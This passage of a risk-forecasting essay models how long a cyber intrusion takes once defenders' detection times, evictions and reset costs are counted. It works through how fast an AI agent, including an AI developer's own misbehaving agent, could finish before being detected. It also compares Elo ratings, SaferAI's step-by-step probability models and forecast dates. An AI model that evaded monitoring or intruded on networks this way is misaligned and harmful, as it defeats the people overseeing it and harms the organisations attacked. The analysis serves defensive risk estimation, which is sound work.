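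No intruder would take exactly 109 hours, the average in the second row. An intruder who avoids eviction finishes in 60 hours, and one who doesn't needs at least 140, because the reset and the successful attempt alone take that long. About nine in ten finish within 200 hours. With a deadline of 30 days, the chance of success is about 91%, since there is time for a second attempt and occasionally a third. Instead of the average, an estimator could more usefully report a 91% chance of success within 30 days, with 60 to 200 hours of work.

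Resets account for about 36 of the 49 hours that the defender adds on average. If all progress survived each eviction, the expected total would fall only from 109 hours to 90. How much survives matters far more against a faster defender. At a median of two days, which Sophos reports for the customers it monitors, the expected total is about 1,280 hours if no progress survives and 270 if all of it does.

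### Using more than one detection rate

The third row of the table does not describe Organisation B well. Its SOC caught the phishing within minutes but was much slower to notice the red team inside the network, so a single rate based on the phishing is far too high for the rest of the attack.

The estimator can give each phase its own rate. Suppose the 10-minute median applies only to the first half hour, which is about the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports, and the 14-day median applies to the remaining 59.5 hours. The intruder survives the first phase one time in eight and the second 69% of the time, so it has about a 9% chance of finishing without an eviction. With an 80-hour reset, the expected total is roughly 920 hours. These numbers are uncertain too, but under them the step that looked impossible with a single rate is difficult, and a persistent attacker might complete it.

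A constant detection rate also fits long intrusions badly. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) mentions dwell times of nearly 400 days. If all intruders faced the same constant rate with a 14-day median, about one in 400 million would last that long. About one in 8,000 would last six months, compared with more than one in nine of Mandiant's recorded cases. The intrusions behind the 14-day median evidently had very different detection rates.

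If a firm publishes the whole distribution of detection times, the estimator does not need to assume a detection rate for the first attempt. About 58% of the intruders Mandiant recorded went undetected for more than a week, so the chance of staying undetected for seven and a half days is slightly lower than that. The formula gives 69%. I would use the recorded share for a first attempt on an unknown network, and the formula only to explore what happens after an eviction.

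### From human hours to an AI agent's hours

For an AI agent, the estimator needs both the hours a human expert would take, which indicate whether the agent can do the work at all, and the time the agent would take, which determines how long the defender has to notice it.

An agent that needs the same 60 hours as a person can work around the clock and finish in two and a half days. With the 14-day median time to detection, its chance of escaping detection is 88%, compared with 69% for the person, and its expected total working time is 74 hours instead of 109. If it did the work in 15 hours, it would escape detection 97% of the time.

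These percentages assume that the agent is no more visible each day than a human intruder. If doing three days' work in one made it three times as visible, its chance of escaping detection would fall to 69%. The estimator could use 69% to 88% as a range until someone measures how detection changes with an agent's pace. The chance could be below 69% for an agent that is more visible than a person doing the same amount of work.

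A human estimate of the time lost to a reset may not apply to an agent either. A person might need most of the 80 hours to study the network again, while an agent with good notes could repeat its earlier steps quickly. But if each new foothold depends on an employee opening an email, the agent has to wait just as a person would.

### Other ways to put a number on the step

The simplest alternative is to multiply the unopposed time by a fixed factor. A forecaster can do this for hundreds of steps in an afternoon, and the assumption is easy to see. But the right multiplier grows with the length of the step. At the 14-day median with an 80-hour reset, it is about 1.5 for a 6-hour step, 1.8 for a 60-hour step and 3.4 for a 240-hour step. On the enterprise range that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, their main comparison gives a multiplier of 3 for one AI defender and 1 for the other. A multiplier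 also gives a finite time for every step, even those that are practically impossible. A fixed multiplier is acceptable for a first pass over steps with little opposition.

Separate figures for weak, typical and strong defenders, as in the table above, avoid some of these problems and show readers how much the estimate depends on the target. But it is hard to decide beforehand which label fits a real organisation. In IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says the gap between CISA's two organisations "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". If she is right, an outsider who judges a SOC by its tools could easily put it in the wrong category.

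If readers want a single figure, the estimator can average the chances of success but not the times. If the three defenders in the table are equally likely, a single attempt has a 55% chance of success.

#### Ratings like those in chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. Applied to an attacker rated A and a defender rated D, the attacker's expected score is:

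1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 76%. Ratings suit contests in which both opponents keep improving, because the expected score depends only on the gap between their ratings. Researchers can update the ratings after each contest without estimating λ or r.

Ratings do not give a time, however, and they depend on the contest's rules. In the matches between AI teams that Balassone and colleagues ran, only 3 of the 11 decisive wins came from capturing flags. If every team that broke in without scoring had then captured a flag, attackers would have had nine such wins. A time limit longer than 15 minutes might also have produced quite different ratings. A stable rating can hide changes during a contest, which is the concern about average scores in *Bounded Reasoning*. Ratings would be useful for choosing between two defensive systems, but an estimator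 would still need timed contests to say how many hours each one adds.

#### Probabilities for each part of the attack

Another option is to divide the attack into parts and ask experts how likely each part is to succeed. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has done this in some detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They divided each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the chance of success at each part given success at the one before. Multiplying these gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds:

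P(success) = P(s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁) · … · P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

They then multiplied by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage per successful attack. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how they carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's range.

An opposed step takes longer mainly because it needs more attempts. For ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues assume that a successful attack takes 10 person-days. Half of all attempts fail after about one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed, for an average of 4.25 person-days per attempt. They put the chance of technical success at around 10%. Dividing 4.25 by 0.1 gives about 43 person-days of work per success, more than four times the 10 that a successful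 attack takes.

The average effort per attempt suggests that a ten-person gang could make about 150 attempts a year. Past numbers of successful attacks suggest 350, and the income needed to keep a gang motivated suggests 400. The paper's final estimate is 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The two higher figures are not independent, because both assume a 10% success rate. If the true rate were 20%, they would fall to 175 and 200, much closer to 150.

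This approach can leave out the time needed to reset after a failed attempt, because a gang that fails against one small company can attack another of the tens of millions that exist. For an intruder who has to return to the same defender, the number of attempts per year would depend on that reset time and on what the defender learned from the last attempt.

Murray and colleagues treat defences indirectly. The ransomware model has no separate part for avoiding detection, because the experts are supposed to include that risk when they estimate the other probabilities. Each part either succeeds or fails, so the model can't represent an intruder who loses half their access. It also leaves out how defenders might respond to attackers' use of AI, partly because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They acknowledge these limits and advise against using the exact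 numbers for decisions.

Dividing an attack into parts helps to locate disagreement. It can also reveal a bottleneck, a part that attackers rarely complete without AI, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which more detailed questions produced better estimates, but says the finding may not apply to these models.

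Small errors can compound, though. The ransomware model has 11 parts. If each had an 81% chance of success, the attack would succeed about 10% of the time, but at 90% each it would succeed 31% of the time. Strangely, the model for state espionage put the risk lower with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI at all, partly because the language models that stood in for experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. That scenario is the closest of the nine to a state stealing an AI developer's model, but given this result I would not use its numbers here.

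The nine human experts, who worked only on ransomware against small companies, disagreed much more about quantities, such as attempts per year, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Even so, an estimator may get more consistent answers by asking how likely an intruder is to stay undetected for a week than by asking how many hours the defender adds to the task.

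### Forecast dates when defenders also improve

Forecasters often convert a longer task into a later forecast date. If the time horizon doubles every d months and opposition multiplies the task's length by m, the forecast date becomes d · log₂ m months later. For the 14-day defender, m is 109/60, or about 1.8. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, so the delay would be about four to seven months. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which gives a delay of about five months.

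However, this calculation treats repeated attempts at a 60-hour task as one 109-hour task. After an eviction, an agent that can do 60 hours of work needs a few more weeks and a new foothold to try again, not a longer time horizon. The defender therefore changes the chance of success and the calendar time of each attempt, but not the date when agents become capable of the work.

Some defensive improvements do change that date. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and remove unnecessary internet access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Such measures can increase the unopposed work. Suppose a step takes eight times as long as the agents' current time horizon, and that horizon doubles every 4.7 months. Agents would catch up in 14 months if the network stayed the same, but would need 23 months if defenders doubled the required work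 every year.

Faster detection, by contrast, can make a step harder after agents have become capable of it. Suppose an agent works around the clock and always completes the 60 hours of work if nobody interrupts it. At today's median detection time of 14 days, an attempt succeeds 88% of the time. If defenders halve the median every year and the agent gets no faster, the chance falls to 78% after one year, 61% after two and 37% after three. The chance stays above 50% for only about two and a half years, so if agents cannot do the work until three years from now, their odds will already be worse than even when they start. If agents also halve the time they need every year, the chance stays at 88%.

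Mandiant's median dwell time halved about every 27 months between 2011 and 2023, though it has risen since. At that rate, the two and a half years would become about five and a half. Agents' completion times may be falling faster than that. GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy in little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's median time, although two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that defence will keep pace with attack because both sides use the same AI. Its evidence includes the 15-minute matches and the tests on simulated networks, neither of which shows how fast defenders at real companies are improving. *BlueSTAR* (2026) finds that software already detects suspicious activity and carries out some responses, but people still decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. Companies could become much faster only if they automated those decisions.

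After AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff used language models to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no comparable human baseline, and concludes that such accounts don't establish an advantage for either side. An estimator should therefore give dates for at least two scenarios, one in which defenders stay as they are and one in which they improve as fast as agents do.

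The date also depends on who can use the agent. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match these capabilities during 2027. A forecast for a criminal gang may therefore have to start in 2027, while a forecast for an AI developer's own misbehaving agent can start now.

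### Checking for false precision

A critic could say that a formula with three guessed inputs only makes a guess look scientific. That is a fair objection to reporting "109 hours" alone. The estimator can answer it by changing each input and publishing how far the result moves. The table does this for the 14-day defender, halving and doubling one input at a time:

| Input | Values tried | Chance of finishing without an eviction | Expected working time |
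|---|---|---|---|
| Unopposed work | 30 to 120 hours | 83% to 48% | 49 to 266 hours |
| Median time to detection | 28 to 7 days | 83% to 48% | 82 to 177 hours |
| Reset cost | 40 to 160 hours | 69% | 91 to 145 hours |

The unopposed work has the largest effect on the expected time, so measuring more accurately how long skilled people take would improve this estimate more than a better figure for the reset cost. If all three inputs are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the expected time ranges from 35 to about 820 hours, and the chance of finishing without an eviction falls from 91% to 23%. This method is therefore too imprecise to distinguish a step that takes 100 hours from one that takes 120.

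The choice of defender can affect the estimate more than any single row. With w and r unchanged, replacing the 122-day median with the two-day one raises the expected time from 65 hours to about 1,280. An estimator who has a week should therefore spend most of it finding out who would be watching and whether they act on what they see.
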